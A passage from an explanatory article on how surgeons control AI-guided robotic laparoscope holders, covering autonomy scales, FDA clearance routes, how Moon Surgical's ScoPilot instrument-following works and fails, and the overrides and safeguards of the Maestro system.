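# Surgeon control of AI-guided surgical robots and the training of their operators

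## Robotic cameras, AI guidance and the meaning of surgeon control

In robot-assisted surgery, motorised arms hold or move the instruments, the camera or both, while a surgeon directs the operation. Hospitals began using these robots in the 1990s. *Robotic-assisted surgery* (2025), guidance from the Royal College of Surgeons of England (RCS England), puts the worldwide total at nearly 17 million operations by the end of 2024, including more than 2.68 million that year. Most surgical robots only carry out the surgeon's own hand movements. Some newer systems add artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly software that recognises instruments and organs in video. Depending on the system, this software steers the camera inside the patient or marks things on the surgeon's screen. Makers say the surgeon stays in control of these systems, but "control" can mean several different things.

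### An ordinary keyhole operation

In keyhole surgery of the abdomen, the surgeon works with long, thin instruments through small cuts and cannot see the organs directly. A laparoscope, a rod-shaped camera with a light, goes through one of the cuts and sends a picture to a screen. The surgeon's hands are busy with the instruments, so someone else has to hold the camera. *Robotic Endoscope Control Via Autonomous Instrument Tracking* describes this person as typically another surgeon. Huettl, Lang and colleagues (2020) write in *Rating of camera navigation skills in colorectal surgery* that it is often one of the less experienced people in the room.

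The assistant has the difficult job of keeping the picture still, the working area in the middle and the horizon level. The laparoscope pivots where it enters the body, so moving the handle one way swings the tip the other way. *Solo-surgeon pure laparoscopic donor nephrectomy using passive camera holder* adds that even experienced assistants tire, and that the team must repeatedly stop to clean the lens after it touches tissue.

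Huettl and colleagues tried to measure how well assistants handle the camera. They recorded 20 bowel operations and had four raters, who did not know who was operating, count the errors: a picture off centre, a tilted horizon, an instrument out of view. The raters also counted how often the surgeon had to give a spoken command or correct the camera by hand. The resulting score distinguished assistants who had experience of at least 100 complex operations from the rest. The study found no link between the score and the length of the operation, but with 20 operations and very different patients, it could easily have missed a modest one.

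A poor view matters because the surgeon feels little through the instruments and relies on the picture for nearly everything. The German survey *Technological advancements in surgical laparoscopy considering artificial intelligence* found that about 74% of surgeons were dissatisfied with how the camera moved, and about 40% named dangerous movement of instruments outside its view as a limitation. *Quantifying lens obstructions in minimally invasive surgery* (Łącki, Kalia and colleagues, 2025) brought together five studies and found that fog, smoke or debris obscured the lens between 3.5 and 15 times per operation, and that surgeons had a less than ideal view 19% to 52% of the time. Most of its authors work for vopemed, a company with an interest in the problem, and they concede that nobody has properly measured the harm to patients.

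The best evidence that camera work affects how well a surgeon operates comes from simulation. *Visualisation ergonomics and robotic surgery* cites a study of 84 medical students in which the quality of the camera operator significantly influenced the performance of the person operating. Better camera control could therefore plausibly make surgery safer, but nobody has yet shown how many injuries it would prevent. A robotic camera arm would also not stop smoke from obscuring the surgeon's view.

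### Three kinds of equipment

The best-known surgical robots are console robots such as the da Vinci. In its public guide *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains that the surgeon sits at a console with a three-dimensional view and directs the arms that move the instruments and camera from a cart beside the patient. Software may scale the movements down or filter out tremor, but the surgeon decides what each movement is meant to do. The FDA says that such a device is not really a robot, because "it cannot perform surgery without direct human control".

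A robotic camera holder is a motorised arm that replaces only the human camera assistant, while the surgeon stands at the table and operates by hand with ordinary instruments. AESOP, a camera holder that the FDA cleared in 1993, was the first surgical robot on the US market, according to *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024). *Ergonomics in handheld and robot-assisted camera control*, a randomised trial of a holder named AutoLap, found that the assistant's posture improved greatly, but noted that the surgeon now had sole responsibility for steering the view. Instrument following is meant to lift that burden by having software find an instrument's tip in the video and move the laparoscope to keep it in view. Moon Surgical's Maestro offers this mode as an option. *Integration of a collaborative robotic platform in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*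 (Azagury, Mercoli and colleagues, 2026) describes Maestro as working "under the surgeon's direct control".

Image guidance software marks anatomy or shows an instrument's position on the screen, and the surgeon decides what to do about it. The software doesn't move anything, but a wrong mark can still do damage. *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a 2025 draft by Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, gives the example of software that mistakenly guides a surgeon to cut the bile duct, after which it is too late for anyone to check the advice and take it back.

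Senhance, a console robot from Asensus Surgical, has automated camera control and software marketed as identifying anatomy. Because one product can combine these functions, it makes more sense to ask who controls a particular function than who controls "the robot".

### In the loop, supervising, or absent

Three terms describe how a person and a machine can share a task. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only on a person's command or with that person's approval. Under supervised autonomy, the machine carries out a step by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under full autonomy, the machine would perform the whole operation without any human involvement.

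When a robot sewing a row of stitches proposes each stitch and waits for the surgeon to approve it, the human is in the loop. Under supervised autonomy, the robot sews the row while the surgeon watches, and it keeps sewing if the surgeon looks away.

Writers on surgery use these terms less strictly. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) describes autonomous systems with human-in-the-loop control, and *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026) places the surgeon "in- or on-the-loop", where "on the loop" usually means supervising. Anyone who reads "human in the loop" in a brochure should therefore check whether the machine waits for the surgeon before it acts.

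IEC/TR 60601-4-1, an international technical report on medical equipment with some autonomy, makes finer distinctions. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, it divides autonomy into four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. When the camera follows an instrument, the software repeatedly generates a new camera position, selects it and executes the move, while the surgeon does most of the monitoring. Image guidance can generate an option or help with monitoring, but it does not execute any action.

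### The six-level scale

Most of the field uses the scale that Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Medical robotics*, which they modelled on the levels for self-driving cars. Their example for Level 3 was an artificial leg, so the table uses a surgical example from Lee and colleagues.

| Level | Name | What the machine does | Surgical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Follows the user's commands | A console robot that scales down the surgeon's hand movements |
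| 1 | Robot assistance | Guides or steadies while the person has continuous control | An arm that keeps a hand-guided tool inside a set boundary |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Performs a specific task that a person starts | The surgeon shows where a row of stitches should go and the robot sews it |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Produces a plan that a person selects or approves, then carries it out | TSolution One plans a bone cut for the individual patient and mills the bone |
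| 4 | High autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" operating under a senior surgeon |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Performs an entire operation with no human needed | A robotic surgeon, which in 2017 the authors called science fiction |

For cameras, the most important step is from Level 1 to Level 2. Yang and colleagues define it as a change from continuous to discrete control, in which the person stops guiding every movement and instead starts a task, watches it and intervenes if necessary. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* describes Level 1 dental implant robots, which limit where the drill can go while the dentist holds it, and Level 2 robots, which drill to a plan while the dentist watches.

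Console robots are at Level 0 on the original scale. A camera holder that moves only while the surgeon works a control is also at Level 0, or at Level 1 if it also steadies or guides. When the holder follows the instruments automatically, the surgeon's control becomes discrete, which fits Level 2, although the holder is only moving a camera. The scale doesn't cover image guidance because image guidance doesn't move anything.

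Raters do not always agree on a robot's level. Lee and colleagues use a version of the scale that starts at Level 1, where they put console robots. They rate Senhance at Level 2 and list automated camera control among its key features. Cha, Fuller and colleagues (2025), writing for a committee of American gastrointestinal surgeons in *SAGES tool for assessing robotic surgery systems (STARSS)*, rate Senhance at Level 1. Robotic bone milling is Level 3 for Lee and colleagues and Level 4 for Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*. A level is a rater's judgement, and a manufacturer could probably find a respectable source for either of two neighbouring levels.

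That caveat applies to the count by Lee and colleagues, who searched FDA databases up to December 2023, screened 37,981 records and identified 49 surgical robots. Of these, 42 (86%) were at Level 1, four (8%) at Level 2 and three (6%) at Level 3. None reached Level 4 or 5. The count covers models rather than operations, and only one researcher screened the records. It is also three years old, though *The robotic PIANO*, a review from October 2026, still relies on figures for the same period. Newer evidence is consistent with this count. Cha and colleagues list nine robots for soft-tissue surgery, four of which the FDA authorised in 2024, and rate all nine at Level 1. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has yet achieved full autonomy, though experimental robots have completed some soft-tissue tasks by themselves.

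### Four tests of control

A machine's level does not show whether the surgeon could stop it in time. Lee and colleagues warn that risk depends on the procedure as well as the level. The claim of surgeon control is easier to check by asking whether the surgeon can start the function, see what it is doing, stop it, and finish the task without it. *The robotic PIANO* proposes that every automated function come with a declared operating domain, failure modes, override rights and handover plan, which would provide much the same information.

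A robotic camera should start following an instrument only on a deliberate command, not because someone brushed a pedal, and it should not resume by itself after a pause. The surgeon also has to know when automatic following is unsuitable, which depends partly on training.

Surgeons can easily see what a console robot is doing, because its arms do what their hands have just done. With instrument following, the surgeon needs to know whether the mode is on, which instrument the software is following and whether it has lost track, but the picture on the screen shows only some of this. With image guidance, seeing what the system is doing is the hardest of the four, because a mark in the wrong place can look exactly like one in the right place.

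To stop the robot, the surgeon needs an override, which is an action that replaces or halts the machine's movement. The practical points to check are whether the surgeon can do this with both hands occupied, whether it works in every mode and how long the arm takes to respond. The override is a late step in takeover, the full process of noticing a problem, understanding it and regaining manual control. Even a well-designed override is therefore of little use until the surgeon notices that something is wrong.

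People tend to forget that a surgical team may have to finish an operation without the machine. If a camera holder fails, someone has to hold the laparoscope, but some teams use holders so that they can operate without an assistant. In this "solo surgery", the only other member of the surgical team may be a scrub nurse. With a console robot, the team has to detach the arms from the patient first, and RCS England includes emergency undocking in its recommended training. Yang and colleagues expected in 2017 that surgeons' dexterity and basic skills might decline as robots took over more of the work. Surgeons who have not practised operating without a robot in years will be less prepared to take over if it fails.

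### Maker, regulator, hospital and surgeon

Four parties share the work of ensuring that these answers are satisfactory. The maker designs and tests the controls, writes the instructions and usually provides the first training on the machine.

The regulator decides whether the maker may sell a device. In the United States that is the FDA, and surgical robots have two main routes to market. The more common is 510(k) clearance, for which the maker shows that the device is "as safe and effective, that is, substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*). Some low- or moderate-risk devices are too new in purpose or technology to have a predicate. These can go through De Novo classification, in which the FDA judges the device without comparing it to a predicate (NIH, *De Novo Pre-Submission Meetings*, 2023). If it grants the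 request, the FDA creates a new device type, which may carry special controls (legal requirements that can include training). The new device can then serve as a predicate for later ones (FDA, *De Novo Classification Request*). High-risk devices need premarket approval, which is stricter and much more expensive.

The more autonomous robots have mostly come through 510(k), the less demanding of the two main routes. Of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues counted, 44 came through 510(k), including all three at Level 3. Three of the robots that Cha and colleagues rate at Level 1 went through De Novo, the other route, in 2024. The route depends on whether a similar device, called a predicate, already exists. Autonomy can grow in small steps from one predicate to the next, which Lee and colleagues call "predicate creep".

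The FDA regulates medical devices but generally not the practice of medicine. It expects makers of surgical robots to have adequate training programmes, though it does not supervise or accredit the training of physicians. Hospitals are therefore responsible for deciding which surgeons may use a system and for which procedures, a decision known as privileging, and for making sure the rest of the team is trained.

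The surgeon chooses whether to use the function for each patient and usually remains ultimately responsible for the result. It is unsettled how far that responsibility should extend when software moves the camera. RCS England wrote in December 2025 that the UK had no robust regulatory framework for dividing responsibility between the technology and the surgeon.

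## How an AI-guided laparoscope follows an instrument

Moon Surgical's Maestro is a cart with two motorised arms that stands beside the operating table. One arm holds the laparoscope and the other can hold tissue out of the way with an ordinary instrument, while the surgeon operates by hand. In the basic mode, the surgeon moves the laparoscope by hand, and the arm keeps it in place after the surgeon lets go. ScoPilot, an optional instrument-following mode, lets the surgeon steer the view with the tip of an instrument. The FDA cleared ScoPilot in March 2025 (K242323).

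Moon Surgical's application summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its decision, covers most of the steps from video to motor but gives almost no numbers. *Robotic Endoscope Control Via Autonomous Instrument Tracking* is much more detailed because it describes a research system built for a training model, with no commercial product to protect. Together, the two documents give a fairly good picture of how instrument following works.

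### From a video frame to a motor command

The software works from the same picture the surgeon is watching. The laparoscope's camera unit sends its video to a frame grabber, which turns it into separate digital images. The research system received 60 images per second and shrank each to 256 by 256 pixels before searching for instruments, because small images take less time to process. ScoPilot runs on Maestro's own computer, according to a company announcement in Surgical Robotics Technology, *Moon Surgical Receives FDA Clearance for ScoPilot™ on Maestro*. A slow hospital network should therefore not delay it.

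Next, the software has to find the instrument tips. ScoPilot does this with machine learning. Its developers trained a program on many examples instead of writing rules for what an instrument looks like. The examples were recordings of real operations with the instruments already marked, as Azagury, Leclerc and colleagues (2026) explain in *Laparoscopic Roux-en-Y Gastric Bypass with the Maestro™ System*. Moon Surgical then froze the program, so it does not keep learning during surgery.

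The research system finds an instrument's tip in two stages. First, a neural network trained on 1,110 images labels every pixel as either instrument or background. Then the software uses ordinary geometry to thin each instrument shape to a line, find where the line enters the picture, and follow it to the far end, which it takes to be the tip. This laparoscope has two lenses, so the software can also work out how far away the tip is by comparing the two pictures.

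A surgeon usually has an instrument in each hand, and the camera can't centre on both. With ScoPilot, the surgeon chooses which one the camera follows. The research system can also aim at a point between the two tips, which it calculates as (1 − w) × left tip + w × right tip, where w is a number from 0 to 1. At w = 0.5 the camera aims halfway between them, and at w = 0.8 it aims four fifths of the way from the left tip to the right tip.

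The software must also track the camera's movement, because a tip can shift across the picture when either the instrument or the camera moves. ScoPilot calculates a transformation matrix, a set of numbers that relates each image to the one before it. If the tip and the tissue behind it both shift 30 pixels to the left, the camera has probably moved and the instrument has stayed still. If only the tip shifts, the instrument has moved. Moon Surgical does not explain in the summary how ScoPilot uses the matrix, but the obvious purpose is to separate these two cases.

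The software can now plan a path to bring the tip back towards the middle of the picture. The path must be smooth and stay within Maestro's limits on speed, acceleration and force. A control program converts the path into movements of the arm's joints and sends the motors the electric current they need, while sensors measure how far each joint has turned.

The next image shows how much of the error remains, and the cycle starts again. This feedback compensates for small calibration errors. If the arm turns slightly too little, the tip still appears off centre and the software corrects the position on the next cycle. Feedback can't correct a mistake in detection. If the software has marked a fold of tissue as the tip, the arm will centre the fold.

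### The pivot and the control law

The laparoscope passes through a port, a narrow tube in the abdominal wall, and pushing it sideways there would strain the patient's tissue. Engineers therefore make it turn around a fixed point at the incision. The patent *Methods and devices for positioning a surgical instrument at a surgical site* describes this arrangement. The laparoscope can still move in four ways: tilting up or down, tilting left or right, sliding in or out, and rolling around its long axis. The research system uses only the two tilts to follow an instrument. It rolls the laparoscope to keep the horizon level, and a separate command controls the zoom.

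The simplest rule for the tilts is that the camera turns faster the further the tip is from where it should be:

turning speed = gain × angle between the tip and the centre of the view

The gain sets how fast the camera turns for a given angle between its axis and the instrument's tip. Moon Surgical has not published ScoPilot's control law, so this example is only illustrative. Suppose the tip appears 300 pixels to the right of centre and the camera has a focal length (a measure of magnification) of 1,000 pixels. The tip is then arctan(300/1,000), or about 17 degrees, off the camera's axis. With a gain of 0.5 per second, the camera starts to turn at about 8 degrees per second and slows as the gap closes. If the instrument stays still, the gap halves roughly every 1.4 seconds.

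Every step of the chain takes time, so the camera lags behind a moving instrument. If the instrument moves sideways at 50 mm per second and the whole chain takes 0.2 seconds, the camera reacts to a position 10 mm behind the current one. When the tip is 100 mm from the lens, that lag is about 100 pixels on the screen.

Raising the gain makes the camera catch up sooner, but with a delay it can also make the camera turn too far before the correction arrives. In this simple model, a delay of 0.2 seconds causes overshoot when the gain is above about 1.8 per second. Above about 7.9 per second, the camera swings back and forth in ever larger movements. Moon Surgical tested ScoPilot's delay, but the public summary does not include the result.

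A real laparoscope turns around the port, so the lens also swings sideways, which the example ignores. With 100 mm of a straight-viewing laparoscope inside the patient and the tip 100 mm beyond the lens, the arm has to turn only 8.5 degrees to centre the tip, not 17. A controller that ignored this would behave as if its gain were twice as high. A good estimate of depth therefore helps to keep the picture steady.

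A camera that always followed this rule would never stop moving, because a surgeon's instruments constantly make small movements. The usual remedy is a dead zone, an area around the centre where the tip can move without the camera reacting. A single boundary for this zone is not quite enough, because a tip hovering on it would make the camera start and stop repeatedly.

The research system solves this with three zones. The camera starts to move when the tip enters the outer zone and stops when the tip is back in the small target zone in the middle. In the zone between them, the camera keeps doing whatever it was already doing. The surgeon therefore cannot tell from a motionless camera whether following is on.

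### AutoLap and Levita

Instrument following predates the current interest in AI. FDA records show that in November 2015 the agency cleared a version of AutoLap, a camera holder from the Israeli company Medical Surgery Technologies, with this function. The surgeon presses a button attached to a hand or an instrument, and the button sends a radio signal to the system. According to Innolitics' *AUTOLAP SYSTEM*, which reproduces the FDA summary, the button can work like a joystick or make the camera follow a designated instrument. An advantage of following is that the camera can move diagonally. The company tested the new mode on the bench and in animals.

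AutoLap used conventional computer vision, in which engineers generally decide in advance which features identify an instrument, such as straight edges or a metallic colour, and write a program to look for them. According to the paper on the research system, AutoLap's published studies give no technical details of its method. A learned detector can cope with more variety than hand-written rules if the training videos contain that variety, but its developers may find it harder to explain a particular mistake.

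Moon Surgical named AutoLap as one of ScoPilot's two predicates. According to its comparison, the two systems handle video, locate instruments and calculate camera movement in the same way, and the main difference is that one company used machine learning to develop its detector. The comparison is limited because Moon Surgical worked partly from a redacted copy of its competitor's file, and it reported finding little useful information about how AutoLap responds to a fault. The FDA accepted that ScoPilot was substantially equivalent, but this doesn't show that the two detectors make the same mistakes or the same number of them.

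A more recent system, the MARS platform from the Californian company Levita Magnetics, combines robotic arms with magnets that move organs or instruments from outside the body. In September 2025 the company announced that a surgeon at Clínica Las Condes in Santiago, Chile, had removed a gallbladder using an AI-guided version of the MARS camera. The hospital's chief of surgery said the system could automatically keep the instruments in view, according to The Robot Report's *Levita Magnetics’ MARS platform uses AI-guided autonomous camera in first surgery* (2025).

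AutoLap could follow an instrument ten years before Levita's chief executive called this "the first true step toward surgical autonomy". The announcement did not describe the tracking method or give measurements of its accuracy. At that time the autonomous camera was not for sale and had no US clearance. One operation shows little more than that a surgeon could use the system on a patient.

### How Moon Surgical tested the detector

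Precision and recall measure how well software finds objects in images. Precision is the share of the software's marks that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. Suppose an instrument tip is visible in 100 images and the software marks a tip in 90 of them, 81 times in the right place. Its precision is 81 out of 90, or 90%, and its recall is 81 out of 100, or 81%. In surgery, poor precision would make the camera follow things that are not instrument tips, and poor recall would make it lose the instrument.

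Moon Surgical trained and tuned its model with a K-fold procedure, in which developers divide their data into parts and hold back each part in turn to check the model's settings. Scores from this stage tend to overstate a model's performance because developers use the same data to choose the settings. The company therefore tested the finished model on a separate set of videos, which included instrument brands absent from training and tuning.

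Moon Surgical reports its results as AP and AR, which in this field usually stand for average precision and average recall. Developers calculate these by averaging over stricter and looser definitions of a correct detection, so an AP of 90% does not mean that nine out of ten marks are right. For each measure, the company required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to reach its target. If the model had scored 90% with an interval from 86% to 94%, the 86% would have had to reach the target. This is stricter than comparing the score itself, and it is harder to meet with a small test set, which produces a wide interval.

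The test design is sensible, and including unfamiliar brands is a particular strength because hospitals buy instruments from many makers. ScoPilot passed this test, which its maker ran, but the public summary omits the targets, the scores and the number of videos, so outsiders can't tell how hard the test was. The test set also mixed unfamiliar brands with others, so the overall score could be good even if performance on the unfamiliar brands was poor.

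Even a published score would not show how the errors are distributed over time, which matters to the surgeon. At 30 images per second, ten minutes of video contains 18,000 images, and a detector that missed the instrument tip in 5% of them would miss it in 900. If those misses were spread evenly, each would last a thirtieth of a second and nobody would notice, but if they were consecutive, the camera would have no tip to follow for 30 seconds.

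The research system shows that scattered errors can be harmless. It found the instrument tips in only 84.46% of images, but eight people each used it to complete a standard two-handed training exercise five times, without a camera assistant, in an average of 172 seconds.

Moon Surgical also tested how the arm moved in response to the detector, and it tested the complete system on cadavers and with users. These tests are more relevant to surgeons, but the summary doesn't give their results.

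### What can go wrong

Smoke from cautery, blood and a dirty lens all hide detail that the software needs. Łącki and colleagues showed in their review how routine such obstructions are. In *A Novel, Image Based, Active Laparoscope Manipulator*, Forgione, Broeders and Szold attributed much of the smudging to assistants accidentally touching tissue with the laparoscope, and they designed AutoLap partly for that reason. A steadier arm may well touch tissue less often.

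Moon Surgical tested whether ScoPilot detects "malformed inputs", both in single images and in the video as a whole. The term probably refers to corrupted or missing video data. A lens covered in blood is a different problem, because the video data can be intact even when the image is a red blur.

If tissue covers the tip of an instrument, the research system's software places the tip at the furthest visible point of the shaft, so the camera centres the wrong part of the instrument. If something covers the place where the shaft enters the picture, the software doesn't detect the instrument, even when its tip is visible.

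Crossed instruments are harder still because they appear as one connected shape, and the software has to match each tip to its shaft. It chooses the path from the tip back to the edge of the picture that bends least. This resolves many cases, but the paper shows that different arrangements of the instruments can produce exactly the same outline, and then the software has to guess.

If the system misidentifies an instrument, the camera could follow the wrong one. This may be the most confusing failure for the surgeon, because the camera still moves smoothly and keeps an instrument in the middle of the picture. The risk is probably greatest when both hands hold similar instruments. The research system distinguishes the left instrument from the right by where each shaft enters the picture, which works only while it can see those entry points clearly.

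When the instrument's tip leaves the picture, the software cannot measure its position. Holding the camera still is usually safest, because moving it based on an old position could take the view further from the tip. Neither of Moon Surgical's two FDA summaries on ScoPilot specifies what the arm does then or how long the software keeps searching.

The software may also fail to recognize some instruments. In its March 2025 summary, Moon Surgical wrote that ScoPilot detects "all surgical tools" in the picture, but the wording that the FDA (2025) published with another Maestro clearance in June was narrower, referring to "known surgical tools". In June the FDA also approved a plan to retrain the model on more brands and to add cautery hooks as a new class. The version cleared in March had therefore not been trained to recognize cautery hooks, which are among the main instruments in gallbladder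 removal, a very common operation. Surgeons commonly use them to separate the gallbladder from the liver.

Published measurements exist for very few of these failures. The research system's 84.46% is an overall figure from a training model that its authors describe as unrepresentative of real surgery. They write that a clinical version would need new training images with blood, smoke, blurring and partly hidden instruments. Moon Surgical's summaries give no separate figures for smoke, blood, a dirty lens or crossed instruments, or for how often ScoPilot follows the wrong tool. The public summary for AutoLap and Levita's announcement give none either.

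### Results in patients

Two studies from 2026 compare operations with Maestro to ordinary keyhole surgery by the same two surgeons at a French hospital. In the first, Azagury and colleagues matched 54 gastric bypasses with Maestro to 54 without it. The average operation took 62.9 minutes with Maestro and about 75 without. Azagury and colleagues report a 19.3% reduction, but their averages give 16% or 17%, depending on which of two slightly different figures for ordinary surgery is correct. Two patients in the Maestro group and four in the other had complications, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

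In the second study, Azagury and colleagues compared 79 gallbladder removals with Maestro to the last 79 before the hospital introduced it. The average time was 29 minutes in both groups. The times varied less with Maestro (a standard deviation of 10.1 minutes instead of 15.5), which could make an operating list easier to plan. Neither study was randomised, and the comparison operations mostly took place earlier, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed to the results.

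These results provide little evidence about instrument following. Maestro's second arm also holds tissue out of the way, which could by itself make an operation quicker or more predictable. A European version of Maestro already had automatic following in 2024, according to *Upcoming multi-visceral robotic surgery systems*, but neither study reports how often the surgeons switched it on. Similarly, the 1,100 patients in Moon Surgical's announcement were treated with Maestro, but not necessarily with ScoPilot.

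Both studies report no complications related to the device. *Emerging robotic platforms in gynecologic surgery* describes another study with the same result, in which five surgeons used Maestro for 45 operations. These results are reassuring about serious harm, but 178 operations are too few to rule out a rare problem. If the true complication rate were one in 100, there would still be about a one in six chance of seeing none in 178 operations.

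If the camera drifted to the wrong instrument for a few seconds before the surgeon corrected it, that would not count as a complication, so such studies would miss it. Maestro stores event logs, and the version cleared in June 2025 can send them over 5G or Wi-Fi. If the logs record when following starts and stops, Moon Surgical could count how often surgeons have to step in.

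## How the surgeon starts, overrides and stops the robotic camera

Instrument following is a fairly recent way to steer a robotic camera. Wijsman, Broeders and colleagues (2017), in *First experience with THE AUTOLAP™ SYSTEM*, list voice, joystick, eye tracking and head movement as older methods. They accept that these work but say that steering disturbs the surgeon's workflow. The method also affects safety, because it determines what starts, sustains and stops a camera movement.

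### Ways to command the camera

The table describes typical designs, and individual products differ.

| Method | To start a movement | To keep it going | To end it | What an accidental command does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand force | Grasp the laparoscope and push | Keep pushing | Let go | A bump shifts the view while the contact lasts |
| Joystick | Press or tilt it | Keep pressing | Release it | The camera moves while something presses the stick |
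| Foot pedal | Press the switch for a direction | Keep the foot down | Lift the foot | The camera moves until the foot lifts |
| Voice | Speak a direction | Nothing, or repeat the word if each one gives a fixed step | Say "stop" | A misheard word can move the camera until someone cancels it |
| Head movement | Tilt the head, often while pressing a pedal | Keep the head tilted | Straighten up or release the pedal | A glance at a colleague can move the view if there is no pedal |
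| Instrument following | Switch the mode on and move the chosen instrument | Carry on operating | Keep the instrument still or switch the mode off | Ordinary instrument movements start to steer the camera |

Moon Surgical's March 2025 FDA summary, which Innolitics reproduces, gives hand force as the basic method of controlling Maestro. *Upcoming multi-visceral robotic surgery systems* instead describes a foot pedal system that controls both arms, while Salas Parra and Pechman, in a short note for an American surgical society, describe arms that the surgeon moves by hand and locks in place. These accounts may refer to different versions of the robot, so a surgeon who has used one version should check the controls before using another.

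Pushing the laparoscope by hand is easy to understand, but the surgeon has to let go of an instrument to do it. With older mechanical holders, the surgeon also has to unlock the arm and lock it again, which Cadière, Himpens and colleagues (2023) call a cumbersome interruption in *First human surgery using a surgical assistance robotics device for laparoscopic cholecystectomies*. Maestro removes this locking step, but the surgeon still needs a free hand.

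A pedal lets the surgeon move the camera while keeping both hands on the instruments. An FDA summary (2023) describes the arms that Levita sold before it developed its AI camera. One arm holds the laparoscope and the other holds a magnet outside the abdomen. The surgeon first places the laparoscope near the port and presses a button, so that the software can calculate movements around that point. The foot controller works only after this step. The surgeon uses it to select an arm and then presses a switch for each direction. Only one arm can move at a time, but the surgeon can move either arm by hand at any time.

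Even with these precautions, a surgeon who forgets which arm is active could move the magnet instead of the camera, because the same switches move both arms. There may also be a cautery pedal on the floor, and pressing it by mistake could burn tissue.

Voice control keeps the hands and feet free, but the surgeon has to speak and wait for the system to recognise the word while other people in the operating room are talking. With head control, the surgeon's natural movements can trigger commands, so a pedal is useful for confirming that a tilt is deliberate. Bucher, Bruewer and colleagues point out in *Comparison of a surgeon-controlled robotic camera holder with conventional assistants* that most robotic holders add to the surgeon's workload because they need active steering.

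Instrument following removes most of this steering, but moving the instrument can then also move the camera. If a surgeon forgets that following is on and withdraws an instrument to exchange it, the camera may follow it towards the port and away from the area being operated on. Losing sight of that area is a particular problem if it is bleeding.

### Controls that stay on

A held control works only while the surgeon keeps operating it. Joysticks, pedals and hand force usually work this way. A latched control stays on until someone cancels it, like a light switch. Levita's AI camera is an example, since the surgeon can toggle its autonomy on or off, according to Xtalks' *AI in the OR*.

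Moon Surgical calls ScoPilot "on-demand", but its FDA summary does not specify whether the surgeon must keep a control pressed. ScoPilot is meant to let the surgeon keep hold of the instruments, so it seems more likely to stay on after the control is released, although it could also use a pedal that the surgeon holds down.

The difference between a held pedal and a latched mode matters when the surgeon's attention lapses. Suppose the camera is turning the wrong way at 8 degrees per second when the anaesthetist asks a question. With a held pedal, the camera stops almost at once if the surgeon lifts their foot to turn and answer. In a latched mode it keeps turning, and after three seconds it has moved 24 degrees, about a third of a 70-degree field of view.

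A held control is an imperfect check on attention. A distracted surgeon can leave a foot on the pedal, and a startled one may press harder. Some industrial robots address the second problem with a three-position switch, which stops the machine if the operator lets go or squeezes too hard. Held controls can also be tiring, and a surgeon who needs the camera to move throughout a long dissection may reasonably prefer a latched control.

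Manufacturers can make a latched mode safer by having it switch off when the software loses track of the instrument or after a set time, and by requiring a new command to restart it. Latching is an advantage for an emergency stop, because the machine should stay stopped until someone deliberately resets it, even if the person who pressed the button has let go.

### Maestro's safeguards

The table below lists safeguards from Moon Surgical's FDA summary. The middle column relates each one to the four parts of control: starting the function, seeing what it is doing, stopping it and finishing the operation without it.

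| Safeguard | Part of control it serves | What it does not solve |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand activation | Starting | The surgeon may forget that following is on |
| Limits on speed and acceleration | Stopping, by giving the surgeon more time | The camera can still move slowly in the wrong direction |
| Limits on current and torque | Stopping, by limiting how hard the arm can push | A force below the limit may still injure tissue |
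| Duplicate position sensors | Stopping, by revealing a faulty sensor | The arm can move accurately towards the wrong target |
| Status lights and touchscreen messages | Seeing | The surgeon may be looking at the video |
| Detection of malformed video | Stopping, if the software rejects the bad images | Intact video can show nothing but smoke or blood |
| Emergency stop | Stopping | Someone has to notice the problem and reach the control |
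| Brakes that engage on a fault or loss of power | Stopping | The arm may be in the way |

Six of the eight mainly help to stop the arm. None mainly helps the team finish without the arm, although brakes can keep a usable view while the team decides what to do.

If a joint's two position sensors, called encoders, read 30 and 34 degrees, the software may be unable to determine which is wrong, but the disagreement is reason enough to stop.

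Limiting a motor's current limits its torque, or turning force, because torque rises with current. The limit cannot be very low, since the motors also have to hold up the instrument. Moon Surgical tested Maestro with a load of 4.4 pounds (2 kg), which takes about 20 newtons to hold. Unless the software allows for the instrument's weight separately, a limit high enough for that load would let the arm push on tissue with a similar force when it is carrying something light. AutoLap responds to a heavy load by shutting down its motors once the current passes a threshold.

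Maestro has eight lights, on its arms and on a part that Moon Surgical calls the lighthouse. They matter because the company includes "visual supervision by surgeon" among the robot's protections against a single fault. Cadière and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the colours on each arm of an early version showed whether it was idle, moving with the surgeon's hand or holding still, but they did not mention a following mode. Moon Surgical does not explain in its later FDA summaries whether a particular light means that ScoPilot is on. Even if one does, a surgeon watching the video could miss it.

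The automatic safeguards check for faults in the machine. If ScoPilot follows the wrong instrument while the encoder readings agree, the motor currents are normal and the video is intact, nothing triggers the brakes and the surgeon has to override the camera. Azagury and colleagues write in their gastric bypass study that the surgeon can "adjust or override the camera positioning whenever desired", but they do not explain how. Pushing the laparoscope would be the natural way, though it requires a free hand, and the surgeon may be gripping a bleeding vessel with one instrument and using suction with the other.

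Moon Surgical tested Maestro's emergency stop, but its public summary does not give the control's position, the stopping time or the distance the arm travels before stopping. A hospital should find out all three before the first operation and decide who will press the emergency stop if the surgeon cannot.

Maestro has also gained functions since the 2025 clearances. Surgical Robotics Technology's *Moon Surgical Announces Maestro® Software Version 2.7* describes an automated set-up mode that positions the platform to suit the surgeon, the room and the patient's anatomy. The existing brakes and limits may well cover this mode too, but the surgeon needs to learn separately how to start and stop it.

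### When locking the arm is safe

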